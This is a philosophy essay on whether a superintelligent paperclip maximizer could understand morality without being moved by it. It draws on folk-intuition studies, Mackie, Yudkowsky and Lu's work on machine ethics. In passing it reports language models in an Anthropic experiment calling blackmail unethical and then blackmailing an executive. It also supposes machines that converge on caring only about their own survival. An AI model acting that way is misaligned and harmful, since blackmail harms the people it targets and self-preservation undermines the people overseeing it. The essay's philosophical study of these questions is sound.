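Dung's argument also raises a problem for the argument from moral knowledge, which assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent would know the moral truth. This is plausible if knowing the truth only means being able to work out the right answers. If it also means being moved by them, the internalist must first show that great intelligence brings moral motivation, which is what she set out to prove.

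### An agent that predicts everything we say about morality

If the maximizer is as Yudkowsky describes it, it is hard to say what it supposedly fails to understand. It predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong, and it is no worse at predicting anything else. It also needs no special distortion in its mind to keep its understanding from compelling it, unlike a man who avoids asking who sewed his cheap shirts because he suspects the answer would trouble him.

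Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. The maximizer can predict what the ethics committee will decide, which member will object and in what words, and how opinion on such cases will change over the next 50 years. If asked, it can write an argument that would persuade the objector. Someone who read the whole exchange could not find an answer that showed a misunderstanding.

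On Yudkowsky's account, the maximizer does lack something in one sense. It never works out what is right in order to decide what to do, because it ranks its plans by how many paperclips they would produce. To predict us so well, it presumably has to reproduce our moral reasoning in its model of us, as a novelist reproduces a murderer's reasoning to write the murderer's next scene, but it doesn't act on the conclusions. One could call this a failure to understand, though it seems more natural to say that the maximizer understands what is right but isn't guided by it.

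### What could be missing?

On the simplest proposal, the maximizer doesn't understand what is right because such understanding partly consists in giving what is right weight in one's decisions. Noncognitivists can readily explain why, since they think that a moral judgement is, at least in part, an attitude like a desire. But then we can't explain the maximizer's indifference by its lack of understanding, because the indifference *is* the lack of understanding. The explanation would be circular, like that of Molière's doctor, who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. And if the maximizer lacks only an attitude, it isn't ignorant of any fact, so a realist can't correct it by teaching it one.

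Experience is a better candidate for what the maximizer lacks, because we can describe it without mentioning motives. Pearce holds that the maximizer doesn't know what is bad about agony because it has never felt any. But people born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that torture is wrong and want to prevent it. Some wrongs also have little to do with pain, such as breaking a promise to a friend who has died.

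An internalist might say that the relevant experience is caring about someone. This has some plausibility, since we might doubt that a person who had never loved anyone could fully understand grief. But caring about someone already involves having a motive to help them, so the experience the maximizer lacks would include that motive.

The remaining possibility is that the maximizer lacks a special faculty for comprehending moral facts, as Bostrom allows it might. Some realists have believed in such a faculty and called it intuition or a moral sense. It would explain a good deal if it let people reach answers that the maximizer could not, but Yudkowsky's maximizer can predict all their answers. It is like the blind woman with her machine, who can identify every red thing without the experience of seeing red. The faculty would give the maximizer direct access to truths that it can already obtain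 second-hand, and the internalist would have to explain why direct access makes the difference.

She might point out that people who see a child drowning are more strongly moved than people who read a drowning statistic. That is true of us, but the sight moves us because we already care about children.

### What ordinary people say about unmoved agents

Internalists and externalists both claim that ordinary people's intuitions support them. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), Strandberg and Björklund tested this on 176 volunteers, nearly all of them students. In the basic story, Anna watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. They asked the volunteers whether she could think that she is morally required to give some.

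In all, 76% answered yes. The figure was 79% both when the story added that Anna was mentally healthy and when it said that she was deeply depressed, and 60% when she was apathetic. The two equal figures are awkward for conditional internalists, who should expect far fewer people to say yes about a healthy Anna than about a depressed one.

Most people answered no only when Anna was a psychopath, and in that case 42% said yes. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that people think someone without empathy can't make moral judgements, whatever her motives. If so, they might also think the maximizer can't make them.

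In a follow-up study, 81% of the volunteers said that even in a whole society, people could think certain acts morally required without any of them ever being moved to perform one. That counts against communal internalism, a weaker view on which moral judgements must generally motivate the members of a society but need not motivate everyone in it. Even a communal internalist could accept that the maximizer makes moral judgements, because it would be a lone amoralist among human beings who are mostly moved by theirs.

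The phrase "Could it be the case" is unfortunate, however, as Strandberg and Björklund partly acknowledge. Someone may answer yes because nothing in the story rules it out, without having any view about what is possible in principle. In later experiments with Björnsson and colleagues, they asked participants what Anna actually believes. This time she is buying a phone. The shop has two identical ones at the same price, but if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classes not taking it as "morally wrong" but has not "even the slightest impulse" to take it.

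The researchers varied the explanation of Anna's indifference. For comparison, they included a story in which she feels some moral motivation but prefers the other phone for its colour. They asked some people whether Anna understands that her choice is wrong and others whether she believes that it is. The table shows the percentages who said yes.

| Anna's state of mind | She understands | She believes |
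|---|---|---|
| Feels torn, but prefers the other phone | 85% | 80% |
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| Psychopath | 76% | 46% |
| Unmoved for no stated reason | 55% | 36% |
| Calls things "wrong" only because most people do | 51% | 45% |

Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people probably have an internalist conception of moral belief, but the evidence for this is modest. Only 79 people answered the question about belief in the psychopath story, so the 46% result is not clearly different from half. Some of the other groups had only about 40 members. Results in this field also vary a good deal. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had found that 85% of 26 students thought a psychopathic killer really understood that hurting people was wrong, but when Björnsson and colleagues put the same story to 93 people, only 48% thought so.

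We can test Hare's answer against the last row of the table. People were about as willing to say that Anna believes her choice is wrong when she merely follows other people's usage as when she is a psychopath. Björnsson and colleagues infer that we shouldn't give much weight to people's willingness to attribute such beliefs to amoralists, since everyone agrees that merely following usage is not genuine moral judgement.

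But they also asked a third group whether Anna *herself thinks* her choice is wrong. When Anna was a psychopath, 49% said yes, compared with only 20% when she followed usage. If people had taken the psychopath to be speaking in inverted commas, the two figures should have been close. About half seem to have thought the psychopath had a moral opinion of her own and didn't care about it.

People were more willing to say that someone "understands" than to use the other words, and "understands" is the word in the definition of universalist internalism. Three-quarters said that the psychopath understood. Even when the story gave no reason for Anna's indifference, a slight majority said that she understood. An internalist who says that the maximizer doesn't understand what is right would fit ordinary usage better by saying that it doesn't believe it.

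*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* proposes that the whole dispute is verbal. A *thin* belief is just something stored as true, while a *thick* belief also involves some emotion, endorsement or tendency to act. In one story, a sandwich-shop worker who was once honest now lies about his overtime and has no motivation to stop. Only 17% of participants said that he "believes" he ought to tell the truth, but 76% said that "at least on some level" he "thinks" so. A similar gap appeared for a copy editor who no longer cared about correcting comma splices (65% for "believes", 87% for "thinks"), so the pattern isn't limited to morality.

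"At least on some level" is a loose phrase, but people did not apply it to everyone. Only 6% said that a politician who had never supported the poor thought, on some level, that he ought to help them. A more worrying result is that the figure for thin belief fell to 55%, not significantly above half, in a version of the overtime story where Michael knew of no good moral reason to lie.

If the distinction between thin and thick beliefs is sound, the maximizer has only thin beliefs about right and wrong, and the two sides now disagree only about which kind of belief to call moral judgement. But all these stories were about human beings, and how people use the word "believe" doesn't determine what minds can be like.

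### Do AI systems make moral judgements?

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when we should say that a machine has an ethics of its own and isn't just following its designers' rules. Lu sets three conditions, none of which requires consciousness. The machine must be able to work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to do what they require, and be able to revise them when it finds inconsistencies.

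Lu holds that current language models meet none of these conditions, because they produce moral statements by predicting the next piece of text and avoid harmful requests because of external constraints. On this view, the models in Anthropic's experiment that called blackmail unethical and then committed it were not making moral judgements. This is close to Hare's answer, and Dung's reply to Hare applies here too, since the executive is blackmailed whether or not the model made a moral judgement.

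The fact that a language model predicts tokens is weaker evidence that it lacks moral understanding than it seems. Lu says we rightly credit the Go program AlphaGo with insight into the game because it found new strategies that professionals now study, even though it only calculates which move is most likely to win. If a simple description of the mechanism doesn't count against AlphaGo, it shouldn't count against a language model. To judge whether the model has moral understanding, one would have to look at whether it can produce new moral principles that stand up to criticism.

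The maximizer could do that if it were useful. It could also find and repair inconsistencies in a moral theory. But it would lack the intention to do what is right, so by Lu's conditions it has no ethics of its own. This description seems better than saying that the maximizer doesn't understand ethics, because the description separates the ability to reason about morality from the intention to act on it. Lu says that the conditions don't presuppose internalism, and an externalist can accept them, since they concern having an ethics rather than understanding one.

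Lu is less careful about superintelligence, defining it as outperforming every human at a wide range of tasks. Lu counts moral intention among those tasks and infers that a superintelligence would surpass us in that too. But a machine can be better than anyone at working out what a good person would do without intending to do it. Counting the intention as a task builds good ends into the definition of superintelligence.

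Lu also discusses Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank's proposal about moral advice from machines. They ask what someone would have to believe about morality to accept a machine's statements as genuine moral judgements. The least demanding position they find includes externalism. An externalist can accept that a machine judges an act wrong without first finding out whether the machine cares. An internalist who says that the maximizer doesn't understand right and wrong would have to say the same of any other unmoved machine, including one whose moral advice she had good reason to follow.

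## What happens to the idea of rightness under each answer?

A universalist internalist who denies that any machine understands right and wrong unless it is moved by them makes a strong claim to protect one idea about rightness. Her claim is easier to judge once we know why that idea attracts people.

### Why want rightness to move everyone?

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates claims that knowledge always has the upper hand over pleasure. Most people would object that a man can know he ought to stop drinking and still give in. Socrates would answer that tonight's wine seems bigger to this man than tomorrow's headache because it is nearer, and that someone skilled in measuring pleasures and pains would correct for the distance. He calls being overcome by pleasure "ignorance in the highest degree" and concludes that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is evil.

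This doctrine is encouraging because it implies that teaching could cure wrongdoing. But the motive in Socrates' argument comes from a desire for pleasure that his companions already have, not from knowledge. He first gets them to agree that the pleasant is good, and knowledge only helps them get more of it. The introduction to *The Socratic Paradox*, a textbook chapter on the dialogue, likewise explains that Socrates thought we all seek what we believe is most genuinely in our own interest. A parallel argument about the maximizer would show that it never willingly chooses a plan that it knows will yield fewer paperclips. Socrates also says only that going after evil "is not in human nature", so his claim doesn't cover machines.

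The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie found a bolder idea elsewhere in Plato. According to Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Plato held that knowing the Form of the Good, the ideal standard of goodness, both tells a person what to do and makes him do it, whatever he happens to desire. Mackie thought that objective values, if there were any, would have to be like this.

His description combines directing people with moving them. These are different, since a signpost directs a walker without moving him. Someone who wants rightness to do both may fear that it couldn't direct anyone if it didn't move everyone. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky describes people who can't accept a disagreement that is unresolvable even in principle. They think a statement must be an arbitrary personal opinion if some mind could never come to agree with it.

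### Three claims that can't all be true

We can state the conflict over the maximizer as three claims:

- **T (truth):** Some acts are wrong, and a mind could come to understand this.
- **U (universal motivation):** What is right moves every being that understands it.
- **M (maximizer):** There could be an agent that grasps ethics as well as any mind could and wants only paperclips.

If T and M are both true, the agent in M understands what is right and is unmoved by it, so U is false. At most two of the claims can be true. The average number of true claims, over all the possibilities a person considers, is the sum of the probabilities she gives them, so a consistent person's probabilities must satisfy

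P(T) + P(U) + P(M) ≤ 2

The table shows how confident in U someone can be if she is 99% sure of T.

| Probability of T | Probability of M | Highest consistent probability of U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Someone who treats U as certain, because she thinks it is true by definition, has to adjust one of her other probabilities. If she gives M a 30% chance, she can be at most 70% sure that any act is wrong, including torture. Very few people would let their confidence that torture is wrong depend on a forecast about machines.

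### The price of the hidden-flaw reply

Someone who gives the hidden-flaw reply keeps T and U and rejects M. If an engineer then built a machine like the one in M, that person would have to give up T or U. Keeping U would mean concluding that torture had never been wrong. U is about every possible being, so the machine would only reveal what had been possible all along, and building it would not have made torture permissible. It would still be strange to discover in a laboratory that torture had never been wrong, since we would have learned nothing new about what torture does to people.

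She can answer that a respectable theory could be refuted by evidence. A fossil rabbit in rocks older than the first animals would be a serious problem for the theory of evolution, and nobody holds that possibility against the theory. But biologists can explain why the rabbit would matter, whereas the machine's indifference would bear on whether torture is wrong only if U were true. Faced with such a machine, most people would give up U and go on condemning torture. Anyone who expects to do that already thinks that the wrongness of torture doesn't depend on U.

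On the hidden-flaw reply, what capable agents all end up wanting is also evidence of what is right, because understanding what is right moves every such agent. Suppose engineers built a hundred superintelligent machines and all of them came to care only about their own survival. Yudkowsky mentions this outcome as an example of "inevitabilist" theses, on which an AI will end up with a certain goal however people build it. If the machines did converge in this way, the universalist would seem to have some evidence that each agent ought to care only about itself.

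She can reasonably reply that although U implies that rightness moves everyone who understands it, other things could move them all too, as hunger moves all human beings. Survival is useful for almost any goal, so we could explain this agreement without mentioning morality. If a hundred machines learned from the same data, their agreement also doesn't give us a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if machines with different designs and starting goals all gave up those goals for the same new one. Similarly, we trust a mathematical result more when mathematicians reach it independently.

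But the machines might agree on something monstrous. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky announcing that happiness is bad, pain is better and we should kill babies. He says we would still have to decide whether to obey. A universalist could refuse to follow the machines because she is surer that killing babies is wrong than that the machines understand ethics. This is reasonable, just as we would trust a calculator with long division but not if it gave 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. But then she already knows some moral truths without consulting capable agents, and she could learn from their agreement only on harder questions.

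### The price of the redefinition reply

Under the redefinition reply, rightness moves every intelligent being by definition, so that claim can't be refuted. But T, U and M don't contain the word "intelligent", so they still conflict. To protect U, the universalist must also redefine "understand", so that only someone moved by ethics counts as understanding it.

That definition makes U safe, but we could write a similar one for any standard. We could say, for example, that etiquette or paperclips move everyone who *truly* appreciates them. Mackie described a remarkable power that goodness would have over anyone who knew it. The new definition gives goodness no such power and only restricts whom we call intelligent or understanding.

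Saying that truly intelligent agents act rightly is also unlikely to restrain anyone. Suppose a bookkeeper is tempted to steal from a pension fund, and a friend tells her that no truly intelligent person steals. This might stop her if she is vain about her intelligence. Otherwise, the friend would do better to talk about the harm to the pensioners. The paperclip maximizer would care about being called intelligent only if that led to more paperclips.

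A realist's best defence is that her claim describes how minds should work, rather than predicting what intelligent beings do. Similarly, when a doctor says that a healthy heart keeps a steady rhythm, a patient with an irregular heartbeat doesn't refute her. The realist might mean that a mind in good order responds to what is right, and that the maximizer's mind is therefore defective. This view is coherent and may be true. But it concerns what *ought* to move a mind, and an externalist can agree that rightness ought to move the maximizer. Read this way, the claim no longer conflicts with orthogonality.

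### Mackie's conclusion and the nihilist's argument

Someone can instead keep U and M and give up T. Mackie agreed that objective values would move anyone who knew them, and concluded that there are none. He thought such values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* finds two strands in his argument, one about what such values would be and the other about how we could detect them.

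Strangeness alone is a poor reason for disbelief, since physicists have good evidence for particles that usually pass straight through the Earth. *The Argument from Queerness* offers a better reading, in which Mackie argues from economy that we shouldn't believe in objective values because our best account of the world doesn't need them. A maximizer that explained everything around it without being moved by any objective value would give this argument some support. A realist could reply that she never thought values could move every mind, and that the maximizer would show only that they can't.

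Mackie may not have been a nihilist, although many readers take him to have thought that all moral claims are false. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he denied only *objective* moral values. On this interpretation, he thought that moral values exist but depend on our desires, goals and choices. We create morality, as the subtitle of his book suggests. Someone who holds this view can still call torture wrong, just as she can call a contract binding while knowing that people invented contracts.

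A real nihilist goes further and argues that a true moral argument would have to compel everyone, that none compels the maximizer, and that nothing is therefore right or wrong. Yudkowsky replies that this undermines itself, because the nihilist's standard, that values must compel everyone, doesn't compel the maximizer either. If we should ignore any standard that doesn't compel every mind, we should ignore the nihilist's too.

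This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only universally compelling values are worth caring about. It is less effective against a nihilist who, like Mackie, starts from a claim about what objective values would have to be. Such a claim has to be true but need not motivate anyone, so the maximizer could accept it and still make paperclips.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives a fuller answer, using the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there is "really" no heat, or they could conclude that the moving particles are the heat they have always valued. Physics doesn't determine which attitude to take, and neither does consistency, because someone who has lost all interest in warmth can be as consistent as someone who now values the motion of particles. The article therefore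 addresses its argument to people who are still undecided, and suggests that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing. It acknowledges that this argument uses the idea of "should" to defend that same idea, but treats the result as self-consistent.

The comparison with heat is a little too favourable. Moving particles do everything people expected heat to do, such as melting ice, but if people expected rightness to move every mind, there may be nothing that does. When people learned that nobody had magical powers, they concluded that there were no witches, rather than that witches were really herbalists. But physicists kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", even after they had split the atom, because being uncuttable had turned out not to matter much to what atoms were.

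Arbital suggests that universal motivation is not as central to rightness as magic is to witches, since a hunter-gatherer who had never discussed metaethics would have no view about whether rightness must motivate every powerful mind. Most of Strandberg and Björklund's volunteers likewise accepted that someone could make a moral judgement and be unmoved by it, but they were considering a human's judgement, not what moral truth would have to be like.

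### Must a good argument persuade every mind?

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues against the demand for universal agreement. Suppose a transistor in a machine's brain outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts. So for any argument, some possible machine hears it and doesn't accept it. Yudkowsky concludes that being compelled is a property of the mind that hears an argument, not of the argument itself.

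He adds that we can't find an impartial judge by removing all of a mind's assumptions, because that would leave something like a rock. Even two minds that reason correctly from the same evidence can disagree. Suppose each has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One uses Laplace's rule and gives the next ball a (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 chance of being red. The other starts with different assumptions about the barrel, applies the same laws of probability and arrives at 2/7. Their disagreement doesn't mean there is no fact about what the barrel contains.

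The universalist can fairly reply to the story of the grey man that U is about beings that *understand* what is right, and a machine whose response someone has rigged may not understand the argument. Yudkowsky's maximizer needs no such rigging. So *No Universally Compelling Arguments* refutes the claim that a good argument would persuade every physically possible mind, but leaves open whether moral understanding would move every mind that works properly.

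Chris Hallquist extends the point in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), which he wrote after a reader insisted that those subjects, at least, do have universally compelling arguments. He describes several possible minds that would resist them:

- One accepts "if A, then B" and accepts A, but refuses to accept B.
- Another expects the future to be unlike the past. When someone objects that this has never worked, it replies that this is exactly why it should work now.
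- Another is convinced that each ball in an urn had an independent 1/4 chance of being red when a monkey tossed it in. After drawing three red balls in a row, it still gives the next one a 1/4 chance of being red, and it would never learn that someone else had filled the urn differently.

Nobody takes such minds as evidence that logic is a matter of taste. Hallquist also notes that there could be a creationist who resists all evidence about the age of the Earth, and the Earth would be just as old. He argues that if stubborn minds don't threaten the objectivity of science, they don't threaten the objectivity of morality either.

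In the comments, one reader objects that "universally compelling" has two meanings. In the first sense, an argument would have to persuade even a rock or a mind that rejects logic, and no argument could. In the second, it would have to persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The arguments for relativity would eventually do that, but arguments for valuing life might not persuade even a sane and intelligent maximizer. Another commenter defines being sane and intelligent as tending to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. Someone then asks whether the maximizer, which they call Clippy, fails this test by drawing false conclusions about morality. The reply is that Clippy knows what is moral but doesn't care.

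Science has no parallel to that answer, since nobody expects a fact about the Earth's age to motivate anyone, as the universalist expects moral truths to do. Hallquist's comparison shows that a truth can be objective even if some minds reject it, and suggests that a moral truth could be objective even if some minds don't care about it. It can't show that there *are* any moral truths, because minds could also disagree about something that doesn't exist.

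An anti-realist might add that rejecting logic or believing that 2 + 2 = 5 soon gets a mind into trouble, while indifference to morality need not. The realist can answer that some facts, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, are still facts even though being wrong about them would hurt nobody. The anti-realist can still say that we have plenty of other evidence that people eat, and ask for comparable evidence for moral facts.

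### Yudkowsky's account of "right"

Yudkowsky wants to keep moral truth without requiring it to motivate every mind. In *The Meaning of Right*, he begins with a simple machine that saves children. If a train is about to hit a child, the machine works backwards from the child surviving. Flipping a switch would stop the train, pulling a string would flip the switch, and pressing a button would pull the string, so the machine presses the button. For this machine, "should" means roughly "leads to the child living".

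The human standard is far more complicated. It includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great many other questions. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Nobody could write the whole standard down, but Yudkowsky thinks it is what we mean by "right".

On his account, the standard stays the same even if our desires change. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because what he *now* means by "right" depends on what happens to people, not on what he would want after taking the pill. He compares rightness to the remainder when we divide a number of objects by five. With 17 objects, the remainder is 2, even though the objects have no label showing this and a creature that never did division would not notice it.

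The maximizer could therefore know that turning people into paperclips is wrong and do it anyway, because it follows a different standard. Some readers hoped for moral arguments that would persuade any possible mind, and Yudkowsky tells them he can't provide such arguments.

A realist may ask why our standard deserves the name "right". A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* imagines that all humans speak one language, which they call "the Language". When aliens arrive and communicate in their own way, philosophers ask whether the aliens have the Language. They don't, but they obviously have *a* language. The commenter thinks the maximizer likewise has a morality, just a different one. Yudkowsky can reply that the maximizer has values, but that "right" was never a word for values in general. He can also say that our standard is better than the maximizer's,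 but "better" refers to our standard too. A realist who wants a neutral verdict won't be satisfied. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would want a source of morality outside humanity, and what good it would do.

Disagreements between people are a more serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's account. Two people who disagree about eating meat may be applying different standards, and so be talking past each other. Yudkowsky thinks they are usually arguing about what they would both come to believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He expects a good deal of agreement because human brains are so similar. This seems plausible for many disputes, but it is a prediction about human psychology that could be false.

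Yudkowsky doesn't make rightness depend on everyone's consent. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, demands all of it, he says the fair division is still a third each. His account can explain why someone's refusal to be fair doesn't change what is fair, but it may not explain how people in some deep moral disagreements are disagreeing about the same thing.

### Moral truth without universal motivation

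An externalist who is also a realist can treat moral truth as more independent of human psychology than Yudkowsky does. In her view, torture is wrong because of what it does to its victims, and it would be wrong even if human beings had evolved to enjoy it. In Mackie's terms, rightness gives the maximizer a direction but no motive, so the maximizer has good reason to spare people but ignores it.

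Williams would object that the maximizer has no such reason, since nothing it wants connects with sparing people. An externalist who accepted his objection could still say that the maximizer acts wrongly, if she allowed that an agent can act wrongly without having a reason to do otherwise. Some realists would be unwilling to allow that, so they need an account of reasons that don't depend on the agent's motives. But a realist universalist has much the same problem, because saying that moral truths motivate everyone doesn't explain why they would.

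Conditional internalists can also keep moral truth, along with a connection between moral judgement and motivation for agents who meet their condition. How much this achieves depends on the condition. If "practically rational" requires only consistency and skill at choosing means, the maximizer qualifies, and a maximizer that made moral judgements without being moved by them would be a counterexample. If "practically rational" includes being moved by moral reasons, the connection is true by definition. A condition such as "psychologically normal" avoids both problems. It fits what we expect of one another in everyday life, makes no claim about machines, and is closer to what Socrates said about human nature.

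If we gave up universal motivation, we could no longer assume that a sufficiently wise stranger would be kind, and we might have no argument that would move everyone who asked "Why should I be moral?" But if universal motivation is false, believing in it never protected us from wise and unkind strangers or gave us such an argument. Ordinary moral life doesn't depend on that protection or argument either. A parent who asks a child how she would feel if someone took *her* toy relies on the concern for others that most children already have.

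A universalist may still feel that anything that leaves some clear-sighted mind completely unmoved falls short of real rightness, and that feeling is a reason to take U seriously. But if she thinks M is probably true, she can keep U only by becoming less confident that anything is wrong. To do that, she would have to be surer of a general claim about every possible mind than she is that torture is wrong.
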